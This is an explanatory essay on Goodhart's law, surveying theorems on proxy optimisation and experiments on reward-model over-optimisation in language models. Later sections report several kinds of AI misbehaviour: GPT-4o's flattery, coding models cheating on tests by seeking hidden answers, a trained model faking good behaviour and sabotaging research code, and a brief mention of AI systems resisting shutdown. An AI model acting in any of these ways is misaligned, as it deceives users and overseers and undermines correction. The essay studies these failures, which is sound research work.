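Suppose the goal follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is normal and independent with a standard deviation of 2. The average goal value of the options scoring above a threshold then rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the measure is improved by removing all error from options worth more than 1 or less than −1, that average instead stays near 1 at high thresholds. Error can no longer raise the scores of the excellent options, but it can still raise those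 of the middling ones, which vastly outnumber the excellent ones at extreme scores.

Suppose a measure is exactly right except for options worth between −2 and −1, about 14% of the total, whose scores have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of the goal, and the measure's correlation with the goal is 0.8. The options that pass a threshold of 2 are worth about 1.6 on average, but this falls to about 0.5 at a threshold of 3 and about −1 at 4, which is below the starting average of 0. So even without heavy-tailed error, selection can push the average below where it started if bad options produce extreme scores more often than good ones do.

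El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that selecting for a high score on a flawed measure can make the goal worse without limit. In their example, the goal is never above zero and averages −1. The error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, so checking the measure's average accuracy would not reveal a problem with the worst options. Only the tails of the error differ. For an option worth 0, the chance of a very large error x falls roughly as 1/x⁴, while for extremely bad options it falls almost as slowly as 1/x³. As the threshold on the measure rises, this small difference drives the average goal among the options that pass to minus infinity. The theorem shows that such a case exists, but not that such cases are common.

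Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption in two more ordinary settings. When goal and error are jointly normal, and the goal varies more than the error, the average goal still rises without limit. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. The average goal then grows in proportion to the threshold, with slope

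(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The slope is negative only if c is below −a, which cannot happen when the goal varies more than the error. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the slope is −0.25, and an option that scores 8 is worth −2 on average. But such a measure would correlate negatively with the goal from the start, and nobody who had looked at the data would use it. Ruling out harm from a positively correlated measure therefore depends on joint normality. The measure with faulty scores between −2 and −1 has a correlation of 0.8 and still leads to harm, because its errors don't follow the joint normal pattern.

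In their other setting, the goal, which averages 1 and is never below zero, falls towards zero. Options with a lower goal tend to have larger errors. In one version, the chance of an error above 10 is about 37% for an option worth 0.01 and essentially zero for an option worth 1, so an extreme score is a sign of a nearly worthless option. Among options with errors above 10, the average goal is 0.01, and it goes to zero as the threshold rises. A heavier tail makes the fall slower, contrary to what the results on independent errors might suggest. With a lighter tail, large errors are less common, and it takes an even worse option to produce one.

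Researchers have given all these results dramatic names, but the names don't tell us where the fall stops.

| Setting | Name | Average goal at the start | Average goal in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal between 0 and 1, independent power-law error | Strong | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independent error with a much heavier tail than the goal | Catastrophic | The average over all options | The same |
| Goal averages 1, larger errors for worse options | Strong | 1 | 0 |
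| Goal averages −1, thicker tails for worse options | Infinite | −1 | Minus infinity |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose users become attached to what they have already seen. The measure underestimated the strength of this effect, although its correlation with users' real satisfaction was 0.8. Among 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one with the highest measured score provided satisfaction of 986, while the best available provided 56,539, which is a very large ideal loss in Neth's terms. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't report the average satisfaction over all the candidates, or what users would have had without any recommendations, so we can't tell whether there was an actual loss.

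*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that under strong optimisation a harmful regime "plausibly represents the default" for general-purpose AI, because good outcomes require narrow conditions that the gap between what developers want and what they train for is unlikely to meet. The paper adds that nobody can say in advance at what point further optimisation starts to do harm.

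The second point is well supported, since the turning point depends on rare errors and ordinary data contain few of them. The first goes beyond the theorems. When errors are not independent, the average can fall without limit or rise faster than it would if they were, and the theorems don't establish which is more common. That depends on what produces the large errors. If a school's score is far too high because it spent the year drilling past papers, the drilling has probably displaced teaching, so large errors will go with poor education. A score inflated by a clerk's typing mistake has no such connection. Fraud and the neglect of whatever is hard to measure resemble drilling in this respect, so the worry is reasonable wherever these are the main sources of error.

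### Does a more capable optimiser do more harm?

A reader's comment on *Constructing Goodhart* suggests an example in which the harm depends on how far the optimiser can search. The true value of a setting x is e^(−x²), which peaks at 1 when x is 0 and falls towards zero on both sides. The proxy is the first three terms of this function's Taylor series around zero, 1 − x² + x⁴/2. The two are almost identical close to zero, and both are about 0.78 at x = 0.5. At x = 3, however, the proxy is 32.5 while the true value is about 0.0001.

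Suppose two optimisers start at x = 0.5 and use the same proxy. The weaker one can only choose settings between −1 and 1, and it will settle on 0, the best possible setting. The stronger one can choose anything between −3 and 3, and it will go to one end of that range and destroy nearly all the value.

Marklund and colleagues try to show that this is normal for a capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes. Their argument depends on the gap between the contemporary value and what they call the primordial value. Behaviour chosen in ignorance can achieve the contemporary value, while an agent that skilfully maximises an arbitrary goal achieves the primordial value.

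Marklund and colleagues explain how the first can be so much higher than the second with a simple model of policies (ways of behaving) and outcomes. Suppose 90% of policies lead to safe outcomes, but only 1% of the attainable outcomes are safe. This is possible if many policies lead to the same few outcomes, as with the robot that falls over however it moves. Someone who picks a policy at random is safe 90% of the time. A capable agent instead picks the outcome its goal ranks highest and then finds a policy that produces it, so if its goal is arbitrary, it is safe only 1% of the time.

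The gap also shows why the independence argument is not very reassuring here. Under that argument, selection is guaranteed only to do no worse than a random draw from the options. If the options are all the outcomes that a very capable agent could bring about, a random draw is already disastrous compared with leaving things alone.

### How much information does a safe goal need?

Marklund and colleagues ask how much a goal would have to convey about the designer's true preferences for a fully capable agent to stay above a safety threshold. They measure this in bits, where the answer to one yes-or-no question supplies at most one bit. Under their assumptions, the number of bits is at least

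(1 / attainability) × D

Attainability is the chance that an agent which knows the environment could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome has the highest such chance. D is a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), here the safety threshold t and a floor term f:

D = t log₂(t/f) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − f))

The floor term is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results that it averages over.

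With a threshold of 0.5 and a floor term of 0.01, D is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.33 bits. If attainability is 1 in 1,000, the goal must carry at least 2,330 bits about what the designer wants, the size of about 290 characters of plain text. If attainability is 1 in a billion, the minimum is 2.33 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

Dividing by attainability accounts for the chance that a safe outcome the designer describes may turn out to be impossible. She needs to list alternatives so that the agent can go down the list until it reaches one it can bring about. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being possible, the agent will go through about 1,000 on average.

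Any phone can store 290 megabytes, but conveying that much information by answering questions about which of two outcomes someone prefers would take more than two billion answers, even if no answer repeated anything that the others revealed. The difficulty therefore depends on how the designer communicates her preferences as well as on how many bits she needs. The result is also only a minimum, so a goal that carries 2,330 bits may still be a terrible one.

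For a software agent that runs a company's systems, Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers. An outcome there is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. Describing one could take terabytes, and a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. But D grows slowly as the floor term shrinks. Lowering the floor term from 0.01 to one in a million raises D only from 2.3 bits to about 9. With a threshold of 0.5, D reaches a terabyte only if the floor term is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Safe records could conceivably be that rare, since nearly all possible strings of data are gibberish. But a designer could rule out nearly all of those strings at once by telling the agent that gibberish is bad, and the theorem doesn't account for this.

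The argument assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a blackout on Monday is terrible would reveal nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Real preferences aren't like this, and a designer can convey a great deal with a few general statements.

Marklund and colleagues recognise the problem and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, but attainability is now the chance of bringing about some outcome in the group. They argue that this chance need not be higher than before. It equals the chance for any one member of the group if each policy has a single definite result and the outcomes in a group are always either all possible or all impossible.

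The result depends heavily on this extra assumption. Suppose instead that a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with its own independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being possible. The chance that at least one is possible is then about 63%, and the minimum number of bits drops from 2,330 to fewer than 4. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether the same obstacles block every outcome in a group. A drought might rule out every version of a plan to run an energy grid on hydroelectric power. But there are many ways to supply electricity, and some of them will usually be possible. So the claim that a safe goal needs an impractical amount of information is only as strong as the claim that broad classes of good outcomes are hard to attain. Marklund and colleagues call their treatment of groups an extreme case and leave a fuller one to later work.

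### Goldilocks' law and overfitting

Marklund and colleagues prove that a proxy can still be useful when it conveys only a little about what the designer wants, a result they call Goldilocks' law. In their model, the agent balances a high proxy score against closeness to its default behaviour, which is what it would have chosen in ignorance. The weight on the proxy score is λ. When λ is zero, the agent sticks to its default behaviour and achieves the contemporary value. As λ grows without limit, only the proxy score matters.

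According to the theorem, however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ will let the agent do better than the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of the default policies must have a chance of turning out better than others, since otherwise a hint about the designer's wishes would be useless.

This is only an existence proof. It doesn't specify which proxy to choose or how to find a suitable λ, and the improvement may be tiny. It also doesn't show that every proxy has a helpful range. In the school example where only poor schools get the bonus, a moderate threshold helped and an extreme one hurt, but a test that always ranked poor schools above good ones would do harm under any pressure.

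Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, makes a broader and less formal claim, which he calls the strong version of Goodhart's law. He argues that if people optimise a measure effectively enough, the thing they care about will become much worse than if they had done nothing. His examples include standardised tests and cash bonuses for scientific papers. He admits that his examples may be facile, and they only illustrate the claim, because he doesn't compare them with what schools or journals would have been like without the measure.

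His main evidence is overfitting, where a model matches its training examples more and more closely while its performance on new cases first improves and then gets worse. He recognises that selecting lucky errors can explain a widening gap between the score and the goal, but not a fall in the goal itself, which agrees with the independence argument. His explanation is that overfitting is worst when a model's capacity roughly matches the difficulty of its task.

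He illustrates this by fitting curves to ten data points. A model with 4 parameters (adjustable numbers) cannot pass through all the points, but it follows them smoothly. A model with 10 parameters is just able to pass through every point, but only by swinging wildly between them. A model with 10,000 passes through every point and stays smooth between them. Adding parameters therefore makes the curve between the points worse and then better again.

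Goldilocks' law describes the opposite pattern, in which limited capability gives the best results and unlimited capability the worst. The two patterns are compatible because "capability" means different things in each. The large curve-fitting model can satisfy the proxy without doing anything extreme elsewhere. The agent that Marklund and colleagues describe uses its extra capability to reach outcomes that score even higher on the proxy, and under their assumptions most of those outcomes are worth almost nothing. Sohl-Dickstein lists greater capability as one possible remedy for overfitting, but he thinks it is a terrible idea to make institutions better at pursuing the wrong goals and hope for the best.

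## What happens when AI systems are trained hard on a stand-in for what people want?

Researchers can train the same language model ten times from the same starting point, optimising a little harder for the proxy each time, which nobody can do with a school reform and its test scores. Researchers can also keep a copy of the model from before the training, so they don't have to guess at the baseline.

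### Training on approval

A language model first learns to predict text, and the likeliest text is often neither helpful nor true. To get better answers, developers show people several answers to the same request and ask which is best. People are slow and expensive, so developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score for how much people would probably like it. The language model then writes a great many answers, the reward model scores them, and a procedure called reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so the training maximises

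score − β × drift

where β sets the price of drift.

The score can be wrong because the reward model wrongly predicts what people would approve of, or because people approve of an answer that isn't good. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives a simple example of the first error, a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The error matters little while apologies are rare, but training a model to maximise the score makes them common.

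### Summaries that people preferred

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, contains an early case of the second error. The team used 60,000 human judgements to train a model to summarise Reddit posts, and did the same for news articles. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. But the model was mostly copying, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but none about copying. In its summary of the work, OpenAI concluded that the models were probably exploiting the labellers' reliance on simple heuristics.

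The proxy left out paraphrasing, which fell almost to its minimum on the news articles. The summaries fell short of what Ziegler and colleagues had hoped for, but they improved on one important measure, accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each task, only 6 of the untrained model's were accurate on each, compared with 26 of the trained model's on Reddit and 29 on news.

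*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, returned to the Reddit task with better data. OpenAI's account of the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, explains that the team hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, and kept checking whether they agreed with the researchers. Training began from a model already trained to imitate human-written summaries. A model with 1.3 billion parameters that learned from human feedback beat one with 12 billion that had only imitated people. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model to the original human ones 70% of the time. They also liked long summaries, so the models drifted to the maximum length allowed. Correcting for length lowered the preference rate from 70% to 65%.

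Stiennon and colleagues then deliberately over-optimised against the reward model by training a series of models with smaller and smaller penalties for drift, and asked people to judge the summaries. Quality rose at first, and the best summaries had a predicted score about equal to that of the top 1% of human-written ones. As the penalty shrank further, people liked the summaries less while the predicted score kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

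This shows that the summaries became worse than they were at the peak, but not that they became worse than the starting model's. OpenAI published an example that suggests the worst models' summaries did. A 28-year-old man had asked Reddit whether he was too old to start gymnastics. One ordinary summary reads "28yo guy would like to get into gymnastics for the first time" and adds his question. The over-optimised one begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with an obscene demand for a change of policy. A model that only imitated Reddit users would seldom write a worse summary. But this is one example, and OpenAI chose it as an illustration.

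The researchers used the same method to train the good summariser and the bad ones. The main difference was how hard they optimised for the proxy. Developers who watch for the point where further optimisation makes results worse will stop before reaching it, so we can learn little from their released products about what happens after it.

### A gold standard made of software

Human judgements are too expensive to map that region in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton therefore replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the "gold" score, as the truth. They used this model to label the better answer in each of 90,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on those labels as proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They optimised the language model against a proxy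 alone and used the gold score to measure how good its answers really were.

They applied pressure through reinforcement learning and through best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Both methods move the output away from what the original model would have written. Gao and colleagues measured this distance as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in nats, with zero meaning no change. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9 nats and the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

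They set the starting model's average gold score to zero, so a negative score means worse than before. The gold score rose and then fell as the pressure grew. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly, α is how fast the gold score improves at first, and β is how fast the improvement wears off. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

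A gold score that rises and then declines has fallen from its peak. The formulas let us work out how much more pressure would take it below zero. Under best-of-n, the peak comes at d = α/2β and the return to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence. Here is the curve for made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
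| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 4 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 0 |
| 200 billion | 25 | −1.25 |

Best-of-n applies so little pressure that it would rarely do worse than the starting model. Within the experiment's limit of 60,000 answers, the fitted curve can return to zero, the starting model's level, only if it peaked at 2.5 nats or earlier, which corresponds to picking the best of about 32 answers.

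Reinforcement learning can more easily move a model far from its starting point. Under its formula, the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the d of the peak, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. In a separate post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI reported typically reaching around 10 nats, in settings such as summarisation, before the true objective began to fall. By the formula, such a run would be back at its starting level at about 74 nats. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty for drift, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. So d grows roughly in proportion to the steps, and a run that peaks after 1,000 steps would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700. These estimates extrapolate a long way from a fitted curve, and Gao and colleagues advise caution about doing so.

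### What size changes

Larger proxies did better. Under reinforcement learning, α was about the same for proxies of every size, while β shrank smoothly as they grew. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, the gold score starts to fall later with a larger proxy, and falls more gently. More data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

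Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not do more damage. It started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The theorems of Marklund and colleagues suggest that more capable optimisers do more harm, so one might have expected the larger model to peak earlier. But two sizes are weak evidence for a trend, and Gao and colleagues thought neither model was powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

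Independent, normally distributed error cannot fully explain the fall in the gold score, because with such error alone, the score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, because strong optimisation favoured answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. Some newer methods adjust the language model directly from people's choices, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4, another language model, preferred the answers.

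### How true is the true score?

The gold score in these experiments also comes from a model, and that model makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado; the proxy score rose to 0.90 and the gold score fell to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes as a "structural vulnerability", which had a higher gold score than the sponge, 0.55.

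Such an experiment cannot detect an error that the gold model and the proxy share, because both scores rise together. Anthropic's variant, which RLHF Book describes, has a similar limitation. It splits the human judgements in half, trains a reward model on each half, optimises against one and checks the result with the other. If the people who supplied both halves are fooled by confident nonsense, both reward models will probably reward it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people really want. Judged by what people really want, the damage could therefore be larger than the gold score indicates, or smaller where the gold model wrongly marks an answer down.

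### A goal with its sign reversed

Ziegler and colleagues also reported an accident while training a model to continue text in a positive tone. A change to their code reversed the sign of the reward, so the training pushed the model in the wrong direction.

Reversing the whole objective would have rewarded drift as well as low scores, and the model would have ended up writing gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model still lost points for straying from natural language. In effect, it was now maximising

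−score − β × drift

which calls for fluent text that people rate as low as possible. The labellers' instructions were to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations. The model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a way for any labeller to halt the run could have prevented it.

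They called the result "maximally bad output". On the scale for the town's schools, this is close to the lowest reachable level, well below what neglect would produce. In the other cases, training does harm because the score is inaccurate, but here a more accurate score would have made the output worse. The better a reward model identifies what labellers dislike, the more reliably a reversed objective produces it. The output was "maximally bad" only by those labellers' instructions, however, and explicit text is far from the most harmful thing that a model could write.

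### Flattery in GPT-4o

The best-known failure in a released product began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote, and three days later the company began to withdraw the update. In an account published that May, OpenAI said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

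The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. Before release, the new version did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI released it.

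OpenAI itself judged the new version worse than the one it replaced. It published no figure for how much worse it was, and its account of the cause is a diagnosis that it did not test by experiment. There is experimental evidence of a related weakness in reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how strongly certain superficial features, such as wordiness, predict the preferences of people and of trained models. The correlation was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people, so the models tended to favour features that people slightly disliked.

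OpenAI could undo the update because it still had the old model, and most recorded cases can be reversed the same way. But restoring an old model doesn't undo what users did on the updated model's advice.

### Measurements from 2026

Newer training methods often replace the single approval score with a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer should meet. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) followed one such run on medical questions and used a separate, harder set of health questions for the gold score. The proxy and gold scores both rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 the proxy score had reached 72%, 44 points above the gold score, which had therefore fallen slightly from its peak to roughly 28%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

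The clearest example of a model becoming worse than it was before training comes from law. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tested a legal-reasoning model on the same 320 questions before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers also grew by 86 words on average and used more citations and legal jargon, and a measure of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

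Accuracy fell early in training. On a separate set of 84 questions, it was 50% after 15 of the 476 training steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45. The correlation between the proxy and true accuracy stayed near zero during training, so the proxy was poor from the start rather than one that worked until it was optimised too hard. The paper's subtitle describes the behaviour as "strategic abstention", which suggests that part of the lost accuracy came from questions the model declined to answer. Those refusals would leave a client worse served than before, but better served than confident errors would.

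*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes an early rise in the true score followed by a decline as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among finished answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) is more cautious. Depending on the conditions, the true score may improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover. For example, a proxy that exceeds the true score by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. The paper also cites a case in which changing a model's instructions raised a proxy, the agreement between the model's stated reasons and the expected ones, from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had picked up the right vocabulary, but it was no more precise at finding defects.

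### Cheating on the test

Much of the recent work concerns models that write code or use software tools, where the proxy is often whether a program passes its tests. "Reward hacking" is when a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the measure instead of doing the task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave coding models hard, unfamiliar problems in an environment that the researchers had secured against leaks. Nearly every model tried to get hold of the answer rather than work it out. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, some tried to recover deleted files from the version-control system, and some looked for hidden tests on the computer. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. According to the paper, the models had learned the shortcut in training environments that did leak answers and kept trying it where it no longer worked. The study did not include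 OpenAI's GPT models.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, a close relative trained without R1-Zero's extra reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats this difference as suggestive evidence that such training encourages exploits, but warns that it comes from one family of models and one set of tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 games and found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict whether it would cheat in another.

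A model's rate of cheating measures how unreliable its score has become, which is Goodhart's law in the strict sense, but it doesn't show that the model's work got worse. A model that cheats on one task in seven may still solve more problems honestly than it could before training. The loss would be clearer if learning to cheat also made the model behave worse elsewhere, and two experiments from 2025 indicate that this can happen.

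### When bad training spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, such as by saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. It gave answers like these about 20% of the time on a few selected questions, and less often on a wider set. The original model never did so on the selected questions. The model was trained to imitate bad examples rather than to maximise a score, so the experiment shows that the effects of narrow training can spread to other behaviour, but not that optimising a proxy causes this.

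Researchers at Anthropic supplied that link later the same year, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to fake good behaviour, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage research code, none of which the training had rewarded. Ordinary safety training then fixed its behaviour in chat, but the problems persisted on longer tasks with tools. The researchers set up these conditions on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

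In both experiments, training on the same bad output did much less damage when the context made that output acceptable. When the users in Betley's training data said they wanted the insecure code for a security class, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. When the Anthropic team told the model during training that cheating was allowed, it still cheated, but the cheating mostly no longer led to other misbehaviour.

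## How can a failing proxy be noticed and dropped in time?

A developer whose model gets worse in training can go back to a saved copy. A town can't restore its old schools so easily, so it would benefit from a proxy that never fails, but Neth argues that it is unlikely to find one. According to decision theory, people should maximise a utility function, but they still have to choose the function. A broad one covers everything they care about, so nobody can write it down or calculate with it. A narrow one, such as income or test scores, is easy to use, but under conditions like Actual Balance, maximising it for long enough leaves things worse than before. Neth calls this a dilemma for optimisation and thinks it affects cost-benefit analysis as well as AI.

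Doing without an explicit utility function doesn't avoid the problem. Decision theorists have proved that people whose preferences are consistent in certain ways, such as preferring a to c if they prefer a to b and b to c, act as if they were maximising some utility function, even if they never write it down. Neth points out that consistency doesn't limit what the function contains, so a consistent AI system could still kill everyone. Having the system learn people's preferences doesn't avoid the problem either, because under suitable assumptions that is equivalent to learning their utility function.

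### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose replacing the proxy at regular intervals, and they give a rule for choosing the next one. It uses the sensitivity of each feature, which is roughly how much true utility an extra unit of resources would add if it went to that feature:

sensitivity = (change in utility per unit of the feature) / (change in cost per unit of the feature)

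The new proxy should contain the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the optimiser must hold all the others constant.

Their website example can show how this works. Because the four features count equally and the limit is on the sum of their squares, the scarcest feature is always the most sensitive. Suppose each proxy is the plain sum of the two features it contains:

| Proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
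|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Revenue and diversity | 5.48 | 2 | 5.48 | 6 | 18.95 |
| Engagement and well-being | 5.48 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.90 |
| Revenue and engagement | 5 | 5 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.95 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Each proxy moves resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most, and the site reaches the best possible total. If the designers had kept revenue and engagement as the proxy throughout, the total would have ended at about 14.1.

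The second proxy includes community well-being, which the designers had left out because it was hard to measure. Neth objects that the rule requires people to measure every feature, and to measure true utility as well so that they can work out the sensitivities, and that anyone who could do this would have little need for a proxy. People would also have to hold the other features constant, even if they can't observe them, while the optimiser has an incentive to cut them. The proof relies on Compactness too, which excludes bounded utilities.

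Neth still accepts that people should revise a proxy once they see its flaws, including when the proxy is a test of machine intelligence. When a program masters chess, sceptics say that chess was not what they meant by intelligence, and others accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth thinks moving them is often reasonable, because chess was only a proxy. This defence seems right if the revision identifies what the old test missed, since otherwise no result could count against the sceptics.

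### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's more modest proposal, which he calls "chill optimization", only requires people to know whether true utility is rising or falling. They maximise the best proxy they have, stop when true utility starts to fall, look for a better proxy and begin again. A head teacher who can't quantify the quality of education may still be able to tell that it is declining.

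This procedure doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, since the first step may already do harm. It only keeps the harm small, and only if people can stop. Laws or institutions may require a school to keep pursuing a target everyone knows is failing, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Neth cites some evidence of such resistance in current language models, though he notes that it is unclear how much is role-play. He considers this an easier problem than constructing an ideal proxy.

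The sooner people notice that a proxy is failing, the less harm it does. In the world of happiness and beauty that starts with 3 of each, the total rises from 6 to 6.58 and then starts to fall. Suppose the optimiser gives up one unit of beauty a year from that point, so that the total is 6 after one year, 5.17 after two and 4.25 after three. Someone with up-to-date annual figures will stop at 6, the starting total. If her figures are a year old, she will stop at 5.17, and if they are two years old, she will stop at 4.25, when no beauty is left.

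Even up-to-date figures can mislead when other things are changing. Under a rule of stopping at any decline, the town would have dropped a testing programme that was doing some good in the case where its main employer closed, and kept one that was doing damage in the case where the excellent teachers arrived. Leaving some similar schools out of the programme would help separate its effects from those of other changes.

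Neth adds that outside events might push the world into conditions where the proxy no longer works. Good early results are not very reassuring either. In an example from Cross and colleagues, an agent's choices keep changing under weak optimisation and settle on the state people like least only as optimisation gets stronger.

### A warning from the proxy itself

Someone who can't observe the true value may still get a warning from how the proxy behaves. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for one in small simulated worlds, such as grids where an agent has to reach a corner or avoid a cliff. For each world they drew a true reward at random and built ten proxies for it, ranging from very close to unrelated. They then optimised each proxy under increasing pressure.

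In 19.3% of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward rose to a peak and then fell. Small falls were much more common than large ones, and the true reward tended to peak earlier and fall further when the proxy was further from it. They measured each fall from the peak, so some of these agents may still have ended up better than the random behaviour they started from.

The explanation is geometric. Each way of behaving is a point in a flat-sided solid, and its position records how often the agent takes each action in each situation. A reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and moving in that direction raises the reward at a steady rate. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, an agent that starts in the interior and heads straight along the proxy's direction will also raise the true reward. Eventually it hits a wall and has to slide along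 it to raise the proxy further, which may lower the true reward. As the agent hits more walls, each unit of movement adds less to the proxy, and the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

This suggests a stopping rule. Let θ be the largest angle by which the proxy might differ from the true reward. The agent should stop when

proxy gain per unit of movement < sin θ × (proxy gain per unit of movement in the open)

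Below this rate, continuing would lower at least one of the possible true rewards within the angle.

The same geometry applies to happiness and beauty, where the limit on resources forms a curved wall. The proxy points towards more happiness, while the true value, happiness plus beauty, points 45 degrees away. Starting from 3 of each, happiness rises freely to 3.58, where the agent meets the wall. Moving along the wall would then add only about 0.55 of happiness per unit of movement, which is less than sin 45° (about 0.71), so the agent should stop. The total is then 6.58, the highest on the agent's path, and finding this stopping point doesn't require anyone to track beauty.

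But somebody had to supply the angle between the proxy and the true value. If they had believed it was at most 10 degrees, the agent would have continued until the total was about 5.67, below its starting value. Karwowski and colleagues warn that when the true angle is larger than the assumed one, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule at all. They suggest estimating the angle with an expensive but reliable method, such as expert judgement.

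The rule is also very pessimistic. If people disliked beauty, so that the true value was happiness minus beauty, the angle would still be 45 degrees and the agent would stop in the same place, even though continuing would only increase the true value. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the kind of world. That is a large loss when four runs in five would have had no fall anyway, and Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

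They also outline a less wasteful version, in which people respond to the warning by getting better information about the true reward instead of giving up. They prove that this leads to the best policy if the information keeps improving. People changing the proxy could use this version to decide when a new measurement is worth getting.

### Several measures at once

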